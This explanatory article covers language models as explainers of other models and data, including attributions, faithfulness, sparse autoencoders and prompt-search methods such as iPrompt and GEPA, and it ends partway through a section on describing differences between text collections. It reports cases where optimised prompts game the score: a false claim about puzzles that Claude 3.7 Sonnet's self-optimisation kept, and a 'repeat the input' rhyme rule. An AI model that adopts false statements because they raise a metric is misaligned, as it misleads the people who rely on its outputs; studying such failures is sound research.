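# Large language models as explainers of other models and of patterns in data

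## What a language model is asked to explain, and how its answer is checked

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers show such a model a collection of data, or the inputs and outputs of another program, and ask it to describe the pattern in words. The explanation may concern a dataset (what separates spam from ordinary mail), a trained model (what makes a particular filter reject a message) or a component inside a neural network (what kind of text increases the component's output). This work belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people.

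The explainer model is the language model that writes the explanation. The subject model is the model whose behaviour or internals are being explained. It can be anything from a spam filter with a few dozen weights to a large language model, and sometimes the same model is both explainer and subject. When a language model explains a dataset, there is no subject model.

### Prompts, probabilities and activations

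A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, define a language model in the usual way, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. The model writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the text. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start.

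A prompt can include worked examples as well as a request. If it contains six e-mails, each followed by the label "spam" or "ordinary", and then a seventh with no label, a capable model will usually continue with a label consistent with the other six. Researchers call the six labeled e-mails in-context examples. They don't change the model's weights, and they affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

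The model's probabilities, as well as the text it generates, can be used to judge an explanation. Suppose the model gives the correct label for the seventh e-mail a probability of 0.6, and 0.9 once someone adds "Messages that offer prizes are spam" to the prompt. The increase measures how much the added sentence helped. Summing the logarithms of the correct labels' probabilities over many e-mails gives the sentence a score.

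As a language model processes each token, it computes activations, the internal numbers that lead from the prompt to the output probabilities. Treating a model as a black box means ignoring its activations and studying only which outputs follow from which inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose this restriction in *Why Should I Trust You?* so that their method would work on any classifier, including future ones.

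### A pattern in data, a rule in a model, a single prediction

UCI's *Spambase* (1999), a public dataset in the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine, covers 4,601 e-mails, each with a label: spam or not spam. It describes every e-mail by 57 input variables, the columns from which a classifier learns. Most are the frequencies of particular words and characters; a few measure runs of capital letters. The ordinary mail came from work and personal files, and as a result the word "george" and the area code 650 indicate that a message is not spam. (One of the dataset's four creators is George Forman.)

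"Messages that mention George are not spam" is therefore a good explanation of this data but a poor one of spam in general. UCI warns that anyone who wants a general-purpose filter must mask such words or collect a much wider range of non-spam email.

Now suppose someone trains a filter on these messages. To keep the arithmetic short, let it use only two of the input variables, the percentages of a message's words that are "free" and "george":

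score = 1 + 2 × (% "free") − 3 × (% "george")

The filter rejects any message with a score above zero. It ignores capitals, so if the spam in the training messages also contains long runs of them, "spam is written in capitals" describes the data but not the filter. A filter's output can also differ from its data because the filter makes mistakes. Classifiers trained on *Spambase* typically misclassify about 7% of messages.

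A single prediction is a different matter again. Take a message in which 2% of the words are "free" and none are "george". Its score is 5, so the filter rejects it. One way to say why is an attribution, a number for each input variable giving its contribution to this one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used method for computing attributions, SHAP. For a linear model whose input variables vary independently, their formula is short:

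$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

Here $w_i$ is the variable's weight, $x_i$ its value in this message and $E[x_i]$ its average over the data. If "free" averages 0.5% and "george" 1%, the average score is −1. Then "free" contributes 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3, and "george" contributes −3 × (0 − 1) = 3. Adding these to the average gives the message's score, −1 + 3 + 3 = 5. Half of the increase towards rejection comes from "george", a word that the message does not contain. In a message that mentions George exactly as often as the average, "george" would have an attribution of zero, although it has the largest weight in the filter.

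Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) also use a spam filter to make this distinction in *LLMs for Explainable AI*. They call an explanation of the filter's behaviour over all e-mails global, and an explanation of its decision on one e-mail local.

Few real models are linear. For a nonlinear model, SHAP adds the input variables one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so in practice SHAP approximates it. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a message with words deleted at random, runs the filter on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

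Attributions of this kind can expose accidental patterns in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out from training for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

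### Proposing, testing and selecting

Most methods that produce sentences instead of numbers follow the same procedure. Researchers put evidence into a prompt, such as messages with their labels or with the filter's outputs. The explainer model writes several candidate explanations. The researchers then score each candidate, preferably on held-out data, and keep the best. Often the explainer model revises these and the process starts again. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the cycle until the score stops improving.

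What counts as a test depends on what the sentence is about.

| What needs explaining | A candidate explanation | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The training messages | "Ordinary mail mentions George." | Use the sentence to predict the labels of held-out messages. |
| The filter | "The filter favours messages that mention George." | Predict the filter's verdicts on new messages, including copies with the name added or removed. |
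| One rejection | "The filter rejected this message because George's name is missing." | Add "george" to this message until it makes up 2% of the words. The score falls from 5 to about −1, and the filter lets the message through. |

Checking thousands of messages against a sentence by hand is slow, so researchers often use a verifier, a model that judges whether a text has a stated property. The verifier's mistakes then affect the score.

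Some tests of an explanation are much more demanding than others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They treat any description of a network's component as a hypothesis and grade the support for it. Support is weak if the description fits only the selected examples it was based on. It is stronger if the description also predicts which unseen cases the component will respond to and which it will not. It is stronger still if the predictions hold for near misses chosen to prove the description wrong.

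The same grading works for the toy filter. The explanation "The filter rejects advertisements" might do well on a random sample of mail, but it fails on "Are you free for lunch?", where one word in five is "free" and the score is 41.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explainer model's answers have to be tested, because language models write fluently whether or not the content is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace models' false statements to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. As recently as August 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation when it asked about false claims circulating online, even after it had written about those claims.

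Gross and Spieker looked for such errors in cases where a language model has to explain another system's decisions. They used small artificial worlds, including a slippery four-by-four grid with holes to avoid, for which software can compute the exact answers to questions such as which move is best or how likely the agent is to reach the goal. Across seven of these worlds, a reasoning model passed 85% of the test cases, a mid-size model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. The questions were about the worlds, not any particular agent's reasons, so passing is necessary for a sound explanation but far from enough to guarantee one.

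An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Most readers would accept the explanation "The filter rejected this message because it promises a free prize", but it is not faithful, because the toy filter has no input variable for prizes. "Because it does not mention George" sounds absurd, but it gives half of the actual reason.

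An explanation can be faithful even when the model's decision is wrong. If the filter wrongly rejects the lunch invitation because it contains the word "free", the faithful explanation is that word. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about language models that explain their own answers, and cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

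Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also reject the argument that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do their work. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the system highlights words, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly counts utility, meaning help towards a user's goal, as a separate quality.

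An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because one simpler than the model loses information and will disagree with it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this for models that explain themselves, by comparing how well other models predict their behaviour with and without the explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those of the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations therefore contained information about the models, though most of the errors remained.

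### Sparse autoencoders

A black-box test cannot explain an internal part of a network, and someone who wants to describe one must first choose a part that has a describable job. Single neurons are often a bad choice. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain, a neuron in a language model tends to respond to many concepts at once. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the activation from that list. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder as

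$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $a$ the list and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. Each entry of $a$ is a latent. The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ hold numbers that the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets negative entries to zero. Training reduces the squared error $\|\hat{x}-x\|^2$. To keep the list sparse, designers either add a penalty $\lambda\|a\|_1$, which grows with the size of the entries, or keep only the K largest entries and set the others to zero.

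A small example has two neurons, three latents and K = 1. The latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5. It keeps only the largest, giving (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation (3, 0) gives 3, 0 and 1.8, so the encoder outputs (3, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (3, 0). If one activation came from an offer of a prize and the other from an invoice, nobody could tell them apart by the first neuron, which has the value 3 in both cases, but they could by which latent is active.

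*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported early on that the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were easier to interpret than the units found by comparable methods. The latents still have no labels, so Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that do not, and ask for a label such as "mentions of dogs". Their SAE, which reads activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 latents, far too many for people to label by hand.

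The latents of an SAE can describe a text without explaining the system that produced it. Jiang and colleagues pass documents through one "reader" model and use its latents to describe the documents, regardless of what wrote them. Applied to the training e-mails, this method would describe the e-mails but not explain the spam filter. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a specialised latent can activate in place of a broader one, so a zero in the list for "commercial offers" does not prove that the message contains no offer.

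### What a sentence adds to earlier tools

Before language models could do this work, an analyst studying a collection of mail might fit a topic model, which returns groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "free, offer, money". The analyst still had to decide what each group meant. Someone studying a network could read the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and write a label by hand, one neuron at a time. Attributions explained individual predictions, but Singh and colleagues observe that it is hard to turn them into an understanding of a whole dataset. Sun points out that scores for single words also miss cases where words matter only in combination. Bilal and colleagues add that a slight change to the input can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

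A sentence can state a combination directly, such as "messages that greet the reader by name and then ask for bank details". It can apply to e-mails that share no distinctive word with the ones that prompted it, and another language model can use it as an instruction for sorting new mail. However, exact SHAP values have to add up to the prediction they explain, while a sentence can be wrong about how the filter behaves, and only a test on the filter will show this.

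## A prompt found by search as an explanation of data

A sentence that describes a dataset can also serve as an instruction. If the outputs in a dataset are the sums of the inputs, a language model should give the correct output more often when "Add the inputs" comes before each example. iPrompt, a method by Singh and colleagues, therefore searches for the instruction that makes a model perform best on the dataset and uses it as an explanation of the data.

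The search is a form of automatic prompting, in which an algorithm looks for the prompt that makes a language model perform best on given examples. Most people who use it want accuracy and don't mind how the prompt reads. Singh and colleagues also want a dataset explanation, a readable sentence stating how a dataset's inputs relate to its outputs. They therefore have to assume that the prompt that works best is also the true description. This assumption holds for some datasets and clearly fails for others.

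### Scoring a candidate

A dataset here is a list of n pairs of text, each with an input $x^i$ and an output $y^i$. Singh and colleagues define the best explanation as

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_{i} \log p(y^i \mid s, x^i)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all fluent strings, and $p(y^i \mid s, x^i)$ is the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct output $y^i$ when prompted with the candidate $s$ and the input $x^i$. The sum is the same kind of score as in the earlier spam example, and the best explanation is the fluent string with the highest sum.

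Here are two candidates for three addition examples, with invented probabilities:

| Input | Correct output | Its probability after "Add the inputs" | Its probability after "Multiply the inputs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 3 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | | −0.43 | −5.40 |

"Add the inputs" has the highest score. The third example doesn't affect the result, because two plus two equals two times two. A vague candidate can also score fairly well. If "Combine the numbers" gave every correct output a probability of 0.4, it would score −2.75, far better than the wrong rule.

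### How iPrompt searches

Nobody can score every fluent string, so iPrompt improves a small set of candidates in three steps.

1. **Propose.** The model reads some examples from the dataset, then the word "prompt" and a colon, and continues the text. For addition it might write "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output".
2. **Rerank.** The algorithm scores each candidate with the formula above and keeps the best, here "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order".
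3. **Regenerate.** It cuts each survivor at a random point and has the model complete the remaining words in new ways. "Sum in order" becomes "Sum", and then perhaps "Sum the numbers" or "Sum all inputs".

The new candidates go back to the second step. In the main experiments, iPrompt kept eight candidates at a time, generated four continuations of each and ran for thousands of steps. It also added some entirely new candidates and required each candidate it kept to start with a different token, so that the search would not end with eight versions of one phrase.

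iPrompt has no separate test of fluency. It relies on the fact that a language model wrote every candidate. For most datasets Singh and colleagues limited candidates to six tokens, and many results break off in the middle, such as "Which city is the capital and".

### Three other ways to find a prompt

An earlier method optimized the same score but did not require the result to be readable. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure what a model had already learned about a task. They used masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, a few "trigger" tokens and a blank, then compared the probabilities it assigned to certain words in the blank.

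The trigger tokens start as placeholders, and AutoPrompt replaces them one at a time. A model represents each token as a vector. AutoPrompt computes the gradient, which shows how small changes to a trigger's vector would affect the log-probability of the correct label. It then estimates how much each word $w$ in the vocabulary would help if it took that position:

$$w_{in}^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{prompt})$$

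Here $w_{in}$ is the word's vector and $y$ is the correct label. The algorithm runs the model with each of the words with the highest estimates and keeps the one that works best.

This procedure does not select for words that form a sentence. The best trigger for RoBERTa, a masked language model, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The model classified 91% of the test sentences correctly using this trigger, and 85% using the handwritten phrase "this movie was". The trigger succeeded in getting the model to classify reviews, but a reader learns nothing from it about what makes a review positive.

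In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) asked a model directly for the rule. Their prompt described a friend who had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. It listed the five pairs and ended with "The instruction was", for the model to complete. They did this for 24 tasks, such as forming plurals or choosing the larger of two animals. They scored each instruction by giving it to a model without examples and measuring how well the model performed on held-out inputs, which they call execution accuracy.

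Instructions from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for instructions written by people and 6.5 for those from the original GPT-3. Some of InstructGPT's incorrect instructions were partly right, such as "Add 's' to the end of each word" for plurals and "Reverse the input" for antonyms.

A few examples can also fit several rules equally well. Honovich and colleagues give the input "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to list the words that contain a T, or the words with three letters. Five examples were usually enough to identify the rule in their tasks, but they expected more ambiguity with complicated rules.

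The Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), adds a selection step to this request. It samples many instructions, 50 by default, scores them on a small part of the data, discards the weak ones and scores the rest on more data. With InstructGPT, the selected instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks. Having the model reword the best instructions and scoring the new versions seldom improved the top one.

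iPrompt's results depend heavily on extra rounds. The likely reason is the model. InstructGPT often wrote a good instruction at the first attempt, whereas Singh and colleagues used GPT-J, a smaller model with 6 billion parameters and no training in following instructions.

### Recovering known rules

Singh and colleagues tested whether iPrompt finds true descriptions by running it on datasets whose rules they already knew. They used ten arithmetic datasets, ten language tasks such as naming a country's capital, and 20 tasks from *Instruction Induction*. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked string was correct. Single-pass generation means asking GPT-J for the rule once, without a search.

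| Datasets | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Single-pass generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Instruction-induction tasks | 28% | 8% | 1% |

The test of correctness was lenient. A string passed if it contained one of a few keywords, which for addition were "add", "sum" and "+". iPrompt's answer for addition was "Create a function named 'sum". Four doctoral students also rated the strings for accuracy and interpretability, and on arithmetic they gave iPrompt 60% of the possible score, AutoPrompt 25% and single-pass generation 20%. GPT-J is very small by 2026 standards, so the gaps between the methods are more informative than the absolute figures.

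Singh and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, where a dataset counts 1 if the first correct candidate is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The full method scored 0.557 on arithmetic, compared with 0.075 when it ran for a single round instead of many.

Hiding the examples from the model while it wrote candidates lowered the score much less on arithmetic, where it was still 0.400. The search could apparently find common operations such as addition from the candidates' scores alone. On the language tasks, the same change reduced the score from 0.278 to 0.015, so the model needed to see the data there to suggest anything useful.

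When the researchers included worked examples in the prompt while scoring candidates, the arithmetic score dropped to 0.071. A model that sees worked examples can infer the task from them, so a correct instruction then has little advantage over a wrong one. The choice of model mattered more for scoring candidates than for writing them. In a separate comparison over 20 tasks, replacing GPT-J with a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.418 to 0.399 when the smaller model wrote the candidates, but to 0.211 when it scored them.

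If a prompt describes the data, it should also help models other than the one used to find it. On arithmetic tasks, the prompts iPrompt found with GPT-J raised GPT-3's accuracy from 28.4% without a prompt to 62.1%, compared with 40.8% for AutoPrompt's strings and 76.0% for the correct descriptions. On the language tasks, iPrompt's prompts helped only a little. GPT-3 scored 7.7% without a prompt, 11.7% with iPrompt's prompts and 37.6% with the correct descriptions.

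### Toxic compounds and protein sequences

Singh and colleagues also tried scientific data, using Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text. One of these experiments, on brain recordings, had no known answer to recover. The first dataset, Tox21, records whether chemical compounds are toxic to 12 biological targets. For each target, they gave Galactica the names of compounds, each with the answer "Yes" if it was toxic to that target or "No" if it was toxic to none of the 12.

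In 67% of the runs, the top prompt contained the letters "tox". A typical one was "Answer yes if the compound is toxic, and Otherwise answer NO". The researchers repeated the search 36 times with empty inputs and outputs to check whether Galactica would write about toxicity regardless of the data. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.0, compared with 0.83 on the real data.

This baseline removes the compounds as well as the labels, so it doesn't rule out that someone might guess toxicity from seeing chemicals marked "Yes" and "No", without examining which chemicals have which label. A stricter control would keep the names and shuffle the labels.

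The protein datasets were harder because Galactica was given only the raw sequence of amino acids, hundreds or thousands of letters long. One dataset contrasted proteins from a database's "Cytoplasm" and "Membrane" categories, and the other contrasted proteins that bind RNA with proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. A relevant keyword appeared among the top 20 prompts in 83% of runs for the first dataset and 33% for the second, compared with 23% when the inputs were empty. With only 12 runs, the second result is too close to the baseline to show much. For the first dataset, a relevant keyword was among the top five prompts in only a quarter of runs, so a scientist who did not know the answer would have had many wrong candidates to rule out.

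### Does the best prompt describe the data?

The best evidence for the premise is a test on four arithmetic tasks. Singh and colleagues filled the gap in the prompt "Return the ____ of the inputs" with each task's keyword in turn and tried every version on every task. GPT-J and GPT-3 did well on a task only when the prompt named the right operation, so for these models and tasks, choosing the most accurate prompt identifies the true rule.

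Smaller models failed with every keyword, so their scores could not be used to find the rule. Larger models have the same limit on harder tasks. Even with the correct prompt, GPT-J got only 54% of the arithmetic answers and 9% of the language answers right, and iPrompt's success on a dataset depended on whether GPT-J could do the task at all. A scientist therefore cannot use the method to discover a rule that the scoring model cannot apply, even if the rule is simple to state.

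Sentiment classification shows a different failure. The model can do the task, but the winning prompt still does not describe it. For IMDB film reviews, iPrompt found "To summarize this review!". GPT-3 did better with this string than with any human-written prompt that used the same two answers, "positive" and "negative". Other winning strings included "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my" and "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something".

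With GPT-J, the prompts iPrompt found were more accurate than the human-written prompts on all four sentiment datasets. On financial news they reached 79.3% accuracy, while the human-written prompts averaged 27.0% and GPT-J with no prompt scored 47.5%. The human-written prompts described the task but did worse than no prompt, so accuracy is not a reliable measure of whether a prompt describes the data correctly.

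Arithmetic and sentiment classification differ in how much the possible answers reveal about the task. The input "2 5" doesn't show whether to add or multiply, so something else has to specify the operation. A review followed by a choice between "positive" and "negative" already makes the task fairly clear. The prompt can still help by making one of the two words a natural continuation of the review, and a fragment such as "To summarize this review!" may do this better than a description of the task.

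The search can also produce prompts that describe the answers instead of the inputs. Singh and colleagues tried iPrompt on 54 datasets about differences between two collections of text, with the answers "yes" and "no". Many of GPT-J's prompts were about those two words, for example "sentence ends with 'no'". With Galactica, iPrompt's mean reciprocal rank was 0.064, no better than the 0.066 for single-pass generation.

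Zhou and colleagues found a wrong rule that scored almost perfectly. The task was to write a word that rhymes with the input, as in "sing" and "ring". Four of the five instructions left after APE's filtering were to repeat the input. Every word rhymes with itself, so the outputs counted as correct, although none of the examples paired a word with itself. The flaw appeared only when the researchers put the instruction in front of worked examples. The examples contradicted it, and accuracy fell sharply.

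### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Before iPrompt, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had tested the premise in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* by writing deliberately wrong prompts and measuring how much accuracy fell. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described this task properly, while others asked for something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

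Models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, learned from a handful of examples just as fast with the irrelevant prompts as with the proper ones. Every model did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading prompt, but the kind varied from model to model. The words that stood for the answers, such as "yes" and "no", mattered much more than the meaning of the instruction.

Most of these models had seen labelled examples as well as the prompt, and a model can infer the task from examples, as happened when Singh and colleagues added them to iPrompt's scoring step. Without examples, most models barely beat chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, which had been trained on many written instructions. T0++, which had the broadest training, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt, though it still did surprisingly well with some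 misleading ones.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a new version of the problem in a much more capable model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One might expect the problem to go away as models get better at following instructions, since a misleading instruction should then produce wrong answers. The study had the model improve its own prompts on expert science questions, unusual arithmetic and Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth.

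Melcer and colleagues studied "textual gradient" methods, which imitate the way engineers train neural networks. The model answers some training questions and compares its answers with the correct ones. It then writes advice on how the answers should change, turns this into advice on how the prompt should change, and rewrites the prompt. If the advice worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should produce bad prompts. The researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones and found no significant fall in accuracy on any of the three tasks. Their tests could reliably detect only large effects, so a small loss remains possible. Even after ten passes through the wrong answers, the prompts did not make the model give them.

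In another variant, the model saw no training data and was only asked to improve the prompt. This raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, so a better score does not prove that the prompt contains anything learned from the data. Prompts written with feedback did even better on the arithmetic and some of the puzzle tests, so the data was of some use. Melcer and colleagues think that the method mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not running out of space, and rarely a lesson from a particular question.

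One of the most successful prompts for Web of Lies contained the sentence "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This is false, because in some puzzles nobody can work out whether a character is lying, and the correct answer is "unknown". When the researchers tested the prompt's eight parts separately, the part with this sentence had a clear effect on accuracy.

The false sentence works because the model answers "unknown" too often. Suppose that "unknown" is correct in 5 puzzles out of 100, and that the model also gives this answer in 20 others. Banning the answer loses at most 5 points, so the score rises if the model solves more than 5 of the other 20. Prompts that truthfully told the model to try several approaches before answering "unknown" did less well, because the model often followed them only in part.

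A prompt can raise the score only by changing what the model does. If the model already acts on a true statement about the data, adding that statement to the prompt won't help. A false statement can help a lot if it corrects a mistake the model tends to make. The sentence about definitive answers describes the puzzles poorly, but it is evidence of how Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers them by default.

### What the longer prompts contain

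iPrompt's strings were six to twelve tokens long. The prompts that optimisers now produce can fill a page, and parts of them look much more like explanations. A leading example is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed for systems that call a language model one or more times. It works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, choosing among those that do best on at least one validation example. A prompt that handles one difficult case can thus survive even if its average is low.
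2. The system answers a small batch of questions with this prompt. GEPA records its reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. Over six tasks it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by 6% on average, and it needed up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. Unlike iPrompt's regeneration step, GEPA shows the model why a candidate scored badly, and its prompts get their detail from this feedback.

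One task was to answer questions that require two rounds of document search. The initial prompt just named the inputs and asked for a search query. The final prompt has a section of "observations and lessons". According to these, the first round often finds documents about one entity, and the missing documents tend to be about something broader that the first ones mention. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

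Someone who has never seen the dataset learns something from this about how its questions work. The prompt also contains advice on wording and format. Because Agrawal and colleagues selected the prompt as a whole, its score is evidence that the combination works, but not that each lesson is true.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (October 2026), Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues measured how much of such a prompt concerns the data. They ran six optimisers on eight models, with 1,118 chess puzzles split equally between training and testing. A language model then sorted the text of the best prompts into worked examples, advice about chess, formatting instructions and descriptions of a role for the model to play.

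The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Its prompts averaged 930 characters, 78% of them worked examples and 22% chess advice. The examples are pieces of the dataset, so they do not explain it. GEPA's best prompts were two to four times as long and had more chess advice, plus formatting instructions and role descriptions.

Every model in this experiment started with the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", which already correctly describes how the outputs relate to the inputs. The optimisers added only help in carrying out that instruction, and four of the eight models gained significantly from it.

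If the added advice were simply good chess advice, it should help other models too. Lesort and colleagues gave each model the prompts found for the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and did not change in two. The prompt that had greatly helped Flash Lite lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models. A prompt found for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised accuracy for all seven others.

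Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so a prompt cannot raise its score by correcting badly formatted answers. This may be why its prompt carried over so well, though one case is weak evidence. When three of the models played against a chess engine from standard openings, the best prompts also did not produce significantly better moves on average.

A reader who wants to learn about the data from a long prompt has to find out which parts of the prompt affect its performance. Melcer and colleagues did this by deleting sections and by testing each one alone. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares successive versions of prompts from optimisers such as GEPA and looks for kinds of edit associated with gains or losses on particular tasks. This analysis is observational, so it cannot show that the edits cause these changes.

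Another option is to restrict what the optimiser may write. *Promptimizer* (2025) lets people filter online content according to their own judgement, using prompts made of rules for what does and does not match. A language model suggests why the current prompt misclassified some of the user's examples, and the tool groups similar reasons. For each group, it may add or edit only one rule, and the user reviews the best suggestions. Each change therefore addresses a recognisable type of mistake, which makes the prompt easier to read as a description of the user's labels.

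Even so, the tool ranks its suggestions by how well the prompt classifies the training examples, and the false sentence about definitive answers did well by a similar standard. A more direct test would be to have a verifier check whether a statement is true of each text, rather than whether it helps a model perform. Systems that describe how two collections of text differ work this way.

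## Describing how two collections of text differ

One way to describe how two collections of text differ is to name a property that is more common in one than in the other, such as "mentions a prize" for spam compared with ordinary mail. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave language models the task of writing such descriptions when given two collections. In their system, a verifier compares texts from the two collections and judges which of them the description fits better.

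### Scoring a description

Call the two collections $D_1$ and $D_0$. A description $s$ defines a function $h_s(x_1, x_0)$, which equals 1 if people consider the text $x_1$ more $s$ than the text $x_0$, and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues score a description by its classification accuracy, the average of this function over random pairs with one text from each collection:

$$CA(h_s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\,[\,h_s(x_1, x_0)\,]$$

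The name comes from a guessing task in which a person receives one text from each collection, in unknown order, and uses the description to guess which is which. A good description leads to more correct guesses.

Human judgements of so many pairs would cost too much, so the verifier supplies them. Let $V(s, x_1, x_0)$ be 1 if the verifier answers "yes" to the question whether $x_1$ is more $s$ than $x_0$, and 0 if it answers "no". The system puts the question in both orders and combines the answers:

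$$\hat{h}_s(x_1, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\big)$$

The result is 1 if the verifier favours $x_1$, 0 if it favours $x_0$, and ½ if it gives the same answer in both orders.

Suppose that 60% of the spam and 20% of the ordinary mail mention a prize, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. There are four kinds of pair:

| Spam message | Ordinary message | Share of pairs | Value |
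|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a prize | Does not | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1 |
| Does not | Mentions a prize | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Mentions a prize | Mentions a prize | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | ½ |
| Does not | Does not | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | ½ |

The score is 0.48 + ½ × 0.44 = 0.70. For any yes-or-no property, the score is ½ plus half the difference between the two percentages. A property true of 40% of the spam and none of the ordinary mail would also score 0.70, and one equally common in both would score 0.5.

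### Sixty candidates and 400 pairs

The explainer model was GPT-3, which could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Zhong and colleagues therefore showed it five texts from each collection, followed by "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and had it complete the sentence. Without constraints, it tended to describe both groups, as in "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The researchers blocked the word "group" and cut the answer off at the first comma or full stop, which left a single property for the verifier to check.

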